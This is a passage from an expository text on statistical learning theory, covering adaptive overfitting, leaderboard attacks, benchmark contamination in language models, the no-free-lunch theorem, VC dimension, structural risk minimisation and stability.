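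If half of the papayas are held out for testing, they do not contribute to training. Leave-one-out error reduces this waste by holding out each example in turn.

The newcomer can also use one held-out set to compare several finished classifiers. This is still selection, but from a short list, and the union bound accounts for it. For 1,000 classifiers scored on 10,000 held-out examples, the margin is 0.023, compared with 0.014 for one.

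A more serious problem arises when the newcomer looks at a score, revises the classifier and scores it on the same examples again. The revised classifier now depends on the held-out data through the earlier score. Dive into Deep Learning calls the result adaptive overfitting, and one of its exercises asks how many scores it takes to leak a whole test set. The newcomer could start by answering "tasty" for all n papayas, then change one answer at a time. Whether the score rises or falls reveals the label of that papaya. After n changes, the newcomer knows every test label without having seen any of them, and can build a memorisation machine for the test set, a lookup table with a test error of zero.

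In theory, no way of reporting scores removes the problem entirely. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a result for questions that may each depend on the earlier answers. Assuming certain computations are hard, no efficient method with n examples can give even mildly valid answers to more than about n² such questions. The error grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions if they don't depend on earlier answers.

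### Climbing a leaderboard with coin flips

Machine learning competitions invite this kind of reuse. On Kaggle, the best-known host, participants submit lists of predicted labels, and a public leaderboard shows each team's score on part of the test set. The rest of the test set determines the final ranking. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how a participant could climb the public leaderboard without learning anything about the problem:

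1. Submit k lists of random labels.
2. Keep the lists that the leaderboard scores at or below an error of 1/2.
3. Submit the majority vote of those lists, label by label.

They simulated this with 12,000 labels, of which 4,000 counted for the leaderboard. A random list is right on about half of those 4,000, give or take 0.8 percentage points. The lists that survive the second step are right on about 50.6% on average. This advantage is small, but the lists are independent guesses, so a majority vote combines their advantages. With k = 1,000, about 500 lists survive, and the vote is right on about 61% of the leaderboard labels, so the leaderboard shows an error of about 0.39.

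On the other 8,000 labels, the vote's error stays close to 1/2 because the leaderboard scores contained no information about those labels.

Picking the best single list out of 1,000 would have achieved much less than the vote, with a leaderboard error of about 0.474. Blum and Hardt prove that the vote's advantage grows like √(k/n), whereas the advantage from picking the best of k fixed lists grows only like √(ln k / n). For 1,001 classifiers fixed in advance, the union bound would limit the gap to 0.036, about a third of the gap that the vote achieves. The vote can exceed this limit because it depends on the scores of all the other submissions, so it was not fixed in advance. Rounding the scores, as Kaggle did to five decimal places, doesn't help much, because the attack still works if the scores are accurate only to about 1/√n, which is 0.016 here.

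Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. A participant therefore learns almost nothing from most submissions and can reach only a limited number of classifiers by reacting to the scores. Blum and Hardt apply the union bound to all of these classifiers. The largest error on the leaderboard then grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions rather than its square root.

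The attack shows only what could happen, but Blum and Hardt also reran a real Kaggle competition on photo quality, with 1,785 submissions from about 200 teams. They found little overfitting even without the Ladder, which produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle's own leaderboard. They suggest that this is because people who use held-out scores only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder.

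### New test sets for old benchmarks

Researchers have scored thousands of models on a few public test sets and used the results to design the next models. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues measured how much this reuse had distorted the scores by building new test sets for two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They drew images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions and tested a decade's worth of models.

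Every model did worse. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. Recht and colleagues split the rise in error into three parts:

new test error − old test error = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling error

The adaptivity gap is how far the old test set understates a model's error on the distribution that test set was drawn from. The distribution gap is how much harder the new distribution is for the model. Sampling error is the chance variation from which images happened to be drawn for the new test set. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, it is unlikely to exceed one percentage point, so it cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

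Later models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than earlier ones did. If adaptivity were to blame, they should have lost more, because their designers had seen more scores. On CIFAR-10, an older method's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 73.1%, while the best recent model's fell only from 98.4% to 95.5%. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images.

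This is good evidence that reuse had not produced false progress. It is weaker evidence that reuse had no effect, because the comparison would not reveal an adaptivity gap of the same size for every model. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports similar evidence from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Researchers observed no overfitting when they tested models on its "lost digits", test images that almost no research had used. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) remarks that the best strategy for doing well on the new test sets was seemingly to keep making small improvements on the old ones.

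One explanation is that models trained for the same benchmark tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them have far fewer than a thousand independent chances to score well by luck. The union bound is pessimistic because it counts this overlap more than once.

In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured a milder form of reuse. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the size of each training step, that a researcher chooses before training. In each run, they trained versions of a model with 30 random choices of these settings, then compared the version that did best on a separate validation set with the one that did best on the test set. They trained 36,000 models in all, on two image benchmarks and three language tasks.

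In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, the two methods picked the same version, so tuning on the test set gained nothing. On a paraphrase-recognition task, this happened in only about one run in eight. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark in the main results, the average gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs, and the rankings of the models hardly changed. Fregonara and colleagues also call the gain statistically significant, but this adds little, because the best test score among 30 versions cannot be lower than the test score of any one of them. The size of the gain is more informative, but it was measured with 30 randomly chosen settings, so it does not show how much a thousand submissions designed to extract labels could gain. When the researchers trained the same models on the test examples, accuracy rose to between 98.9% and 100%.

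### Test answers in the training data

Language models can end up in that last situation by accident. Their developers train them on large amounts of web text, which includes many published benchmarks with their answers, so a score on those benchmarks is partly a training score. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives this as a reason for abandoning a widely used test of software repair. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some tasks.

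Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, looked for the same signs in a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They gave it the first 60% of each competition problem in MATH-500. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, although it had not seen the end of the question. On a newer benchmark, the figures were 0.0% and 2.0%. They also trained the model further, rewarding answers by coin flip. Its MATH-500 score still rose, but the same procedure brought no reliable gain on freshly generated arithmetic. Part of the rise came from the model adapting to the expected format rather than from recall.

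These results show that a model has seen a benchmark, but not what its score would otherwise have been. To measure that, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text with between 0 and 3,162 added copies of the 5,000-problem MATH test set. *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* reports that the models solved almost no problems with up to about 10 copies, but that their scores jumped to the maximum at around 100.

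Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the models on two altered versions of the problems, one with new wording and the same numbers, the other with the same wording and new numbers. Scores fell to the level of models that had never seen the test set, which was at most 0.04%. The models were behaving much like a memorisation machine, which answers stored questions correctly but fails on any question that differs slightly. However, they had at most 344 million parameters, far fewer than leading models, and could solve almost none of these problems without having seen the test set. The experiment therefore isolates memorisation, but it cannot show how much of a more capable model's score comes from memory.

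Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, removed skill from the comparison in a different way. Each of 2,048 programming tasks had four possible answers, and the right one depended on an arbitrary link between a key and a value that nobody could work out from the task. Singh took two copies of each of two larger models and gave one copy extra training on the links for half of the tasks, and the other copy extra training on the links for the other half. The models were right about 25% of the time, which is chance, on tasks whose links they had not been trained on, and between 28.1% and 35.7% of the time on the rest. The gain of 3.2 to 10.7 points therefore came entirely from memory, though that memory was unreliable even after each link had appeared 64 times in training. The gain also remained when the tasks were reworded, unlike the gains in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, presumably because the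 models could still look up the answer by its key.

Contamination also has effects other than lookup. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for texts that pose the same problem as a benchmark question in different words. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the questions in a harder programming benchmark. Standard filters, which look for matching strings of text, removed very few of these texts.

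They then trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles. When the reworded questions made up about 4 in every 10,000 training items, a rate they estimated from their search, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points on the other half, which the models had not seen in any form. A lookup table could not produce this gain, and it is real generalisation by the field's definitions, since the unseen questions come from the same distribution as the seen ones.

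In a related experiment with a higher dose of duplicates, accuracy on a different benchmark of detective puzzles did not improve. Olmo 3 was close to chance on those puzzles to begin with, so they were a weak test of whether the skill transfers. If the skill doesn't transfer, a held-out half of MuSR would accurately estimate the model's error on MuSR questions but overstate how well it reasons about anything else.

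## Measuring what a model class can fit

Held-out data reveal a memorisation machine only after training. Ruling one out beforehand requires restricting the model class, because no learning rule does well on every possible labelling (the no-free-lunch theorem).

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Take any learning rule and any sample size n. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove that some problem defeats the rule at that sample size, even though another rule solves the same problem perfectly. Sutherland (2024), in *Lower Bounds; No Free Lunch*, gives a short proof that uses coin flips:

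1. Choose 2n inputs and make them all equally likely.
2. Flip a fair coin for each input, and let the result be its label from then on.
3. Draw n training examples, run the learning rule on them, and find the population error of the classifier it returns.

The sample contains at most n of the 2n inputs, so a new input is unseen with probability at least 1/2. The coin flip for an unseen input had no effect on the sample. Whatever the classifier answers there, it is wrong with probability 1/2. Even if it makes no mistakes on the inputs it has seen,

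average population error ≥ 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

This is an average over all 2²ⁿ ways the coins could fall. At least one of those labellings must be as bad as the average, so the rule's expected error on it is 1/4 or more. That labelling contains no noise, and a rule that always returned it would make no errors on it.

On the bad labelling, the rule has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, so the failure is not rare. If the error were below 1/8 with probability greater than 6/7, its expected value would be less than 6/7 × 1/8 + 1/7 × 1 = 1/4, contradicting the lower bound of 1/4.

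The minimum average error rises with the number of possible inputs. With 100n equally likely inputs, at least 99% are unseen, so the average error is at least 0.495. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf state the general result that, for any rule and sample size, some noise-free distribution brings the expected error as close to 1/2 as one likes.

Suppose the labels are coin flips and there are 2n possible inputs. A training sample of n draws includes some repeats and leaves about 61% of the inputs unseen, so the memorisation machine's average error is about 0.30. No learning rule can do better, because there are no patterns to find. The machine's weakness appears only on problems where the labels of some inputs carry information about the labels of others.

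### Guarantees relative to a class

In the 1990s, the computer scientist David Wolpert drew the stronger conclusion that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the reasoning with bowls of oatmeal that differ in three yes-or-no features, giving eight kinds. Someone who has tasted six kinds must predict the other two, which have four possible labellings. Any prediction gets both right under one labelling, only one right under two, and neither right under the last. Averaged over the four labellings, every learning rule is wrong half the time.

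Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to averaging over all labellings with equal weight. This amounts to assuming that tasted bowls carry no information about untasted ones, and so that learning is impossible, which they see no reason to accept. The coin-flip proof still establishes the weaker claim that no rule that takes only data as input performs well in every case where some other rule does.

They then point out that ERM takes two inputs, the data and a model class. The union bound guarantees that, given enough data, ERM comes close to the best classifier in a finite class. The opposite rule, which picks the classifier with the highest training error, comes just as close to the worst. On Wolpert's view the two rules are equally justified, but ERM is clearly better relative to a given class of modest size.

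This answer leaves the choice of class unjustified, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept. A newcomer who uses rectangles to predict papayas needs a reason to think a rectangle will do, and that reason will rest on earlier experience, which itself needs justifying. They conclude that the theorem leads back to David Hume's problem of how past observations can support any prediction, but doesn't make that problem deeper. It seems right to stop there. The newcomer can use mathematics to work out what follows from choosing rectangles, and can learn much more from that than from a training error of zero.

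### Shattering and VC dimension

The union bound measures a class by the number of classifiers in it, which doesn't work for rectangles or straight lines because there are infinitely many of each. A better measure is the number of different labellings the class can produce on a finite set of inputs.

A cut-off classifier on the unit interval answers 0 below some point and 1 from that point upwards. There are infinitely many such classifiers, but they produce only n + 1 labellings of n distinct inputs, because the labelling depends only on how many inputs lie below the cut-off.

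The growth function of a class, written Π(n) here, is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on any n inputs. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf call it the shattering coefficient. It is at most 2ⁿ, the number of possible labellings. A class shatters a set of n inputs if it can produce all 2ⁿ labellings of that set. The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. If the class shatters sets of every size, its VC dimension is infinite.

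Cut-offs have VC dimension 1 because they can give any single input either label, but they can never label the lower of two inputs 1 and the higher 0.

Straight lines in the plane, with either side predicting 1, have VC dimension 3. Lines can produce all eight labellings of three papayas that do not lie on one line in the colour–softness square. If all three have the same label, a line that passes outside the triangle they form classifies them correctly. Otherwise one papaya's label differs from the other two, and a line can separate it from them.

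No set of four points can be labelled in every possible way by a line. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or between two of them, no line separates it from the other three. If the four points form a quadrilateral with no corner pointing inwards, no line can label one pair of opposite corners 1 and the other pair 0. Such a line would have to keep the two diagonals apart, but they cross.

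A class needs to shatter only one set of n points to have a VC dimension of at least n. Lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3, even though they cannot shatter three points in a row, where no line separates the middle point from the other two.

Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4. If four papayas sit at the top, bottom, left and right of a diamond, then for any selection of them there is a rectangle that contains those papayas and excludes the others. This is impossible for any five papayas. A rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest papaya also contains the rest, so no rectangle can contain those papayas and exclude the rest.

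The class of all lookup tables has infinite VC dimension, because for any n distinct inputs and any labels, some table stores those inputs with those labels. The class's growth function is therefore 2ⁿ for every n.

### Sauer's lemma

A class of VC dimension d produces all 2ⁿ labellings of some set while n is at most d. Beyond that point the count might have stayed just below 2ⁿ. Several mathematicians independently proved that it falls far below, in a result that now goes by the name of Sauer's lemma:

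Π(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of n. For n ≥ d the sum is at most (en/d)ᵈ, so the growth function either equals 2ⁿ for every n or eventually grows no faster than a power of n.

| Inputs | All labellings | Cut-offs | Lines | Sauer's limit for dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 5 | 14 | 15 |
| 5 | 32 | 6 | 22 | 26 |
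| 10 | 1,024 | 11 | 92 | 176 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 21 | 382 | 1,351 |

The right-hand side of the lemma is the number of subsets of the n inputs with at most d members. A class of dimension d shatters no larger subset, so it is enough to show that, for any set of inputs, the number of labellings the class produces is at most the number of subsets it shatters, including the empty subset.

A set of labellings shatters at least as many subsets of the inputs as it has labellings. The proof is by induction on the number of labellings. A single labelling shatters only the empty subset, so the claim holds in that case. If there are several labellings, choose an input x on which they disagree, and split them into those that give x the label 0 and those that give it 1. Suppose the claim holds for each of these smaller groups. Then the numbers of subsets that the two groups shatter add up to at least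 the total number of labellings. This sum counts a subset twice if both groups shatter it, but in that case all the labellings together also shatter that subset with x added. Neither group shatters a subset that contains x, because x has only one label within each group, so these larger subsets are not yet in the sum and make up for the double counting.

### A bound for straight lines

Two lines that give n papayas the same labels have the same training error, so on the sample an infinite class behaves like a finite one. Their population errors can still differ, because population error depends on how a line labels every papaya that might turn up. Vapnik and Chervonenkis addressed this problem by imagining a second sample of n examples from the same distribution, called a ghost sample, which nobody has to collect.

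Von Luxburg and Schölkopf outline the argument. Suppose some classifier in the class has a generalisation gap above ε. Its error on the ghost sample is probably close to its population error, because the ghost sample was not used to select it, so its errors on the two samples probably differ by more than ε/2. More precisely, if nε² is at least 2, the probability that some classifier has a gap above ε is at most twice the probability that some classifier's errors on the two samples differ by more than ε/2.

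The difference between the two samples depends only on how the classifier labels 2n inputs, and the class can label them in at most Π(2n) ways. Take one of these ways. Its mistakes are spread over the 2n examples, and chance alone decided which examples went into which sample. For most of the mistakes to land in the ghost sample is exponentially unlikely, for the same reason as in Hoeffding's inequality. The union bound over the Π(2n) labellings then gives

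P[some classifier in the class has a gap above ε] ≤ 2 · Π(2n) · exp(−nε²/4)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for ε gives a limit that holds for every classifier in the class with probability at least 1 − δ:

gap ≤ √( 4 · (ln Π(2n) + ln(2/δ)) / n )

For lines and 1,000 papayas, Sauer's lemma limits Π(2,000) to about 1.33 billion, whose natural logarithm is 21.0. With δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is 3.7, so the gap is at most √(4 × 24.7 / 1,000), or 0.31. For 100,000 papayas, the logarithm rises only to 34.8, and the bound on the gap falls to 0.039.

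| Examples | One fixed classifier | Lines | Rectangles | Lookup tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 2.36 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.039 | 0.044 | 2.35 |

The figures for one classifier come from Hoeffding's inequality. For lookup tables, ln Π(2n) is 2n ln 2, which grows in proportion to n. The bound on the gap between training error and true error divides this term by n, so it never drops below 2.35. Since the gap cannot exceed 1, the bound rules out no possible value.

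Even for lines, the limit of 0.31 is weak. The bound allows that a line that mislabels 10% of 1,000 papayas could mislabel 41% of all papayas. Part of the slack comes from Sauer's lemma, which overestimates the number of labellings lines can produce. The exact number for n points in general position is n² − n + 2, and using it lowers the two limits to 0.27 and 0.034. The rest of the slack comes mostly from the proof and from covering every distribution, including unrealistic ones.

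Sharper proofs improve the constants and remove the logarithm of n. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, gives the standard form, in which the number of examples that guarantees a margin of ε is, up to constant factors,

(VC dimension + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

The same expression with a smaller constant is also a lower limit on the number of examples needed. Doubling a large dimension therefore roughly doubles the data needed, and halving the margin quadruples it.

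Sutherland derives a related lower limit on error for noise-free labels by making most of a shattered set rare. One input gets nearly all the probability and the other d − 1 share the rest, so a sample is likely to miss at least half of them. No learning rule can do better than chance on the missed inputs. The resulting error is of order d/n, so even without noise, the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the dimension.

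### Finite dimension is necessary and sufficient

A class is learnable, in the sense that the theory uses, if some learning rule has the following property. For every margin ε and failure probability δ there is one sample size, good for all distributions, at which the rule comes within ε of the best classifier in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. The central theorem of the subject says that for classifiers with two labels these statements are equivalent:

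- the class has finite VC dimension
- the class has uniform convergence
- ERM learns the class
- some rule learns the class.

The earlier results prove that a class with finite VC dimension can be learned. By Sauer's lemma, Π(2n) grows no faster than a power of n, so the exponential factor in the ghost-sample bound drives the bound to zero as n grows. With high probability, every classifier in the class then has a training error close to its true error, so ERM learns the class.

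Finally, suppose the dimension is infinite. For every n, the class shatters some set of 2n inputs, so it contains a classifier for each outcome of the coin flips in the no-free-lunch proof. For any learning rule, one of those classifiers has zero error on a distribution where the rule has an expected error of at least 1/4. No sample size works for all distributions, so no rule learns the class.

Sutherland adds that the hard distribution may change with n, so there may be no single distribution on which the rule keeps failing as n grows. Memorize on a countable domain is an example. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also warn that the equivalence is specific to binary classification. In more general learning problems, some rule may succeed without uniform convergence.

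The theorem compares ERM only with the best classifier in the class, which may be poor. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David split the population error accordingly:

population error of ERM's choice = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the population error of the best classifier in the class, and the estimation error is the additional error of the classifier that ERM chooses. On the simple island, the tasty papayas fill a central square, and the best single line only cuts off a strip along one side where no papaya is tasty. That leaves an approximation error of about 0.35. With more papayas, ERM's population error would get closer to 0.35 but never fall below it. Rectangles have an approximation error of zero, but their dimension is one higher than that of lines.

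The newcomer cannot tell from the VC dimension which of the two classes suits papayas. Sutherland shows this by fixing any labelling f of the square, however erratic, and reversing every rectangle's answer wherever f is 0. Any two rectangles that label a set of points differently still do so after the reversal, so the scrambled class shatters exactly the same sets and still has dimension 4. Its guarantee is also the same, but its classifiers are hopeless for papayas unless taste happens to follow f.

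Sterkenburg concludes from this that the theory gives only qualified support to a preference for simplicity. Simplicity here is a property of the class, and there is no reason to believe that a simple class contains a good classifier. But someone who wants a guarantee has to express what they already believe about the problem as a class of finite dimension. A smaller dimension gives a stronger guarantee, though their beliefs about papayas limit how small they can sensibly make the dimension.

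### Structural risk minimisation

What if the newcomer isn't willing to commit to one class? Vapnik's second method, structural risk minimisation (SRM), allows a whole sequence of classes of increasing dimension. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, describe the rule. List K classes before the data arrive, and divide the failure probability δ equally among them, so that all K bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. Then choose the classifier with the lowest value of

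training error + penalty

where the penalty is the limit on the gap for the first class in the list that contains the classifier. Because the sum is an upper limit on population error, SRM picks whichever classifier has the best guarantee. ERM looks at training error alone.

A memorisation machine fits into this scheme if the classes are lookup tables of limited size. Let class k contain every classifier that predicts "tasty" on at most k stored inputs and "not tasty" everywhere else. Its VC dimension is k, because a table can reproduce any labelling of k distinct inputs by storing the ones labelled "tasty", but no table in the class can label k + 1 distinct inputs all "tasty".

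Now suppose the newcomer has n papayas with distinct ratings, half of them tasty. A table needs an entry for each tasty papaya, so a perfect fit takes k = n/2. The ratio of dimension to examples is 1/2, and it stays at 1/2 however many papayas the newcomer eats. For 1,000 papayas, with classes from k = 0 to k = 500 and δ = 0.05, the ghost-sample bound gives:

| Stored papayas | Training error | Penalty | Sum |
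|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| 500 | 0 | 2.13 | 2.13 |

Each further entry lowers the training error by 0.001 and raises the penalty by more. SRM therefore chooses the empty table, which labels every papaya "not tasty". That classifier is no better than the full table on new papayas, but its training error of 0.50 shows this. With 100,000 papayas, the penalty on the empty table falls to 0.02, while the penalty on the table that fits everything is still 2.12.

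If the newcomer puts the class of rectangles first in the list, SRM has a better option than the full table. On the simple island, some rectangle fits all 100,000 papayas, and its penalty is less than 0.05. Both the rectangle and the full table have zero training error, so SRM selects the rectangle only because its penalty is smaller.

SRM does not always reject tables. With the coarse scale of 100 possible ratings, the class of all tables has dimension 100, and adding more papayas does not raise it. At 100,000 papayas the limit on the gap is 0.054, so a full table's training error is close to its population error. This agrees with the earlier calculation that a few hundred papayas nearly fill such a table. Tables become a problem when the dimension has to grow as fast as the sample.

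Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give two requirements for letting the class grow with the data. When ERM uses a class of dimension dₙ on n examples, its population error approaches the Bayes error if dₙ · ln n / n tends to zero and the approximation error tends to the Bayes error. A dimension that grows like √n meets the first requirement, but n/2 does not. On the unit interval, the tables also fail the second, because even the best table of any size is wrong on half of all new inputs.

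SRM can also reject good classifiers. Its penalties are upper limits, so a large penalty leaves a classifier without a guarantee but is not evidence that it will fail. With little data, SRM may pass over a rectangle that is exactly right and choose a classifier that always gives the same answer. For large neural networks, such bounds are usually too loose to be informative, although many of these networks predict well.

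### One parameter and infinite dimension

The number of parameters in a model class does not determine its VC dimension, although the two are equal for lines in the plane (3) and rectangles (4). Vapnik's standard counterexample is the class of sine curves that predict 1 where sin(αx) is positive and 0 elsewhere. Its only parameter is the frequency α, yet its VC dimension is infinite.

To see why, take the inputs 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, and write yᵢ for the label wanted at 10⁻ⁱ. Then choose

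α = π · (1 + Σ (1 − yᵢ) · 10ⁱ)

For the labels 1, 0, 1, only the second input has label 0, so α = 101π. At 0.1 the curve is sin(10.1π), which equals sin(0.1π) and is positive. At 0.01 it is sin(1.01π), which is negative, and at 0.001 it is sin(0.101π), which is positive. These signs match all three labels, and the same method works for any number of inputs and any labels.

The formula stores the labels in the decimal digits of α/π. Multiplying by 10⁻ⁱ moves digit i next to the decimal point, where it determines the sign of the sine. A single number with unlimited digits is therefore a lookup table. The curve is smooth, but it still memorises the labels, as the polynomial in the papaya example did.

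A computer stores numbers with a limited number of digits. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David observe that a 64-bit parameter can take at most 2⁶⁴ values, so a class with d such parameters has at most 2⁶⁴ᵈ members. A class of M classifiers cannot shatter more than log₂ M inputs, so the one-parameter sine curves have a dimension of at most 64. By the union bound, the gap on 1,000 examples is then at most 0.16. Counting parameters is a reasonable rough guide once each parameter has a fixed precision, but the result depends on how the machine represents numbers, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David offer it only as an estimate.

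### A class of dimension 1 on which ERM fails

The equivalence theorem also has a condition that most textbooks leave out. *Notes on Classes with Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension 1* (Ben-David, 2015) constructs a class of VC dimension 1 on which an ERM rule has a training error of 0 and a population error of 1.

The construction assumes the continuum hypothesis, the claim that every infinite set of real numbers is either countable or as large as the set of all real numbers. It can be neither proved nor refuted from the usual axioms of mathematics. If it is true, one can arrange the numbers between 0 and 1 in an order, unrelated to size, in which each has only countably many before it.

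For each number r, the class contains a classifier that predicts 1 on r and on everything before r in the new order, and 0 on the rest. The class also contains the classifier that always predicts 1. If x comes before y in the new order, every classifier in the class that predicts 1 on y also predicts 1 on x, so the class cannot shatter two inputs. Its VC dimension is 1, the same as for cut-offs.

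Suppose the inputs are drawn uniformly from the interval and every label is 1. Ben-David's ERM rule returns the classifier that predicts 1 up to and including the last training input in the new order. This classifier fits the whole sample, but it predicts 1 on only countably many numbers. Those numbers have total length zero, so a new input gets the label 0 with probability 1, and the population error is 1 at every sample size. An ERM rule that returned the constant classifier 1 would make no mistakes.

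The ghost-sample argument fails because it relies on the probability that some classifier is right on the real sample and wrong on the ghost sample. With one example in each, that happens when the real input x comes before the ghost input y. For any fixed y, only countably many values of x come before it, so the probability is 0. For any fixed x, all but countably many values of y come after it, so the probability is 1. The two calculations would agree if the event had a probability, so it has none. Such an event is called non-measurable.

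Vapnik and Chervonenkis included a measurability condition in their original proof. Lines, rectangles and other classes with an ordinary geometric description satisfy it, so the example does not matter in practice. But it does show that finite VC dimension is not enough by itself for every ERM rule to succeed, contrary to what is commonly stated.

### Falsifiability

Vapnik compared capacity with the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that a scientific theory must be refutable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. A class that can produce every labelling of every sample rules nothing out. For example, no set of distinct papayas could refute a newcomer's theory that some lookup table describes papayas, whereas five papayas can be enough to refute the theory that some rectangle does. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) goes further and treats finite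 VC dimension as, in some sense, a necessary and sufficient condition for scientific induction to be possible.

Popper defined the dimension of a theory as one less than the smallest number of observations that could refute it. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf explain how this differs from the VC dimension. Three points in a row with labels 1, 0, 1 refute the theory that a line separates the labels, so Popper's dimension for lines is 2, and it stays 2 for flat boundaries in higher-dimensional spaces. The VC dimension of those boundaries is one more than the dimension of the space. The two differ because Popper imagined a scientist who picks the most revealing experiment, while Vapnik and Chervonenkis assumed that the data arrive at random, and a random sample will hardly ever contain three points exactly in a row.

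*The Combinatorics of Falsification and Hypothesis Testing*, a 2022 paper, uses an example about whole numbers to show that a class can be open to refutation and still have infinite VC dimension. The example is a class that shatters every finite set of odd numbers but no set that contains an even one. One such class is the class of all sets of odd numbers. A single even number with the label 1 refutes it, yet it can memorise any labels on odd numbers.

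*A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) objects to comparing Popper's simplicity with VC dimension, because Popper's simplicity belongs to a single hypothesis and VC dimension to a class. It adds that a measure of the class ignores the steps by which an algorithm arrives at one classifier. *Falsifiable implies Learnable* (2014) keeps the connection with Popper but proposes measures it considers more direct. The objection about steps matters outside philosophy too, since two learning rules can use the same class and differ greatly in how much their outputs depend on individual examples.

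## Measuring how a learning rule depends on its examples

The VC dimension is a property of the model class, so it cannot distinguish between two learning rules that use the same class. The memorisation machine and the nearest-neighbour rule can both fit any labels on distinct inputs, so both need a class of infinite VC dimension. But on the unit interval, the nearest-neighbour rule soon predicts well, while the memorisation machine never does.

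Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, measure how much the classifier produced by a learning rule changes when one training example is removed. They trace the idea to Rogers and Wagner, who used it in 1978 to analyse nearest-neighbour rules.

### Deleting one example

The five training inputs from the unit interval are 0.12, 0.31, 0.47, 0.68 and 0.90, with label −1 below 0.5 and +1 above. The machine's default output is +1. Deleting the example at 0.12 changes the machine's output there from −1 to +1 and leaves it the same everywhere else. Deleting the example at 0.68 changes nothing, because the default already matches the label.

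Bousquet and Elisseeff define several kinds of stability. When a classifier is simply right or wrong, three of them come down to the following:

- hypothesis stability is the probability that deleting a training example changes whether the classifier is right about a new random example
- pointwise hypothesis stability is the probability that the deletion changes whether it is right about the deleted example
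- uniform stability is the largest change that any deletion from any sample can cause at any input.

A lower value means a more stable rule. For n examples on the unit interval, the values are:

| Measure | Memorisation machine | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis stability | 0 | at most 1/n |
| Pointwise hypothesis stability | 1/2 | about 1/(2n) |
| Uniform stability | 1 | 1 |

By the first measure the machine is perfectly stable, and so more stable than the nearest-neighbour rule. A new input has probability zero of landing on the deleted point, so the deletion almost never changes the machine's prediction. By pointwise stability the machine is unstable, because it misclassifies the deleted example whenever the label is −1, which is half the time. Uniform stability doesn't help here, because with right-or-wrong scoring it can only be 0 or 1, and Bousquet and Elisseeff point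 out that 0 means the rule always returns the same classifier.

The change at the deleted point is also what makes training error misleading. Take a fresh example z. A classifier trained without z gets it wrong with a probability equal to its expected population error. Now put z into the sample in place of one of the training examples and retrain. The probability of a mistake on z is now the expected training error, because z is a training example like any other. Therefore

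expected generalisation gap = P[wrong on z, trained without z] − P[wrong on z, trained with z]

For the machine this is 1/2 − 0. Its gap is exactly the advantage that an example gains from being in the table.

### Leave-one-out error

To compute the leave-one-out error, delete each example in turn, retrain on the rest, and test the result on the deleted example:

leave-one-out error = (number of examples i that the classifier trained without i gets wrong) / n

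On the five examples, the machine is wrong about 0.12, 0.31 and 0.47 when each is deleted in turn, so its leave-one-out error is 3/5. The nearest-neighbour rule is wrong only about 0.68, whose closest remaining neighbour is 0.47, so its leave-one-out error is 1/5. Both rules have a training error of zero. As the number of examples grows, the machine's leave-one-out error approaches 1/2, its population error. On the papaya grid with fixed labels, the machine's leave-one-out error equals the newcomer's earlier estimate of population error, which was based on ratings that occur only once.

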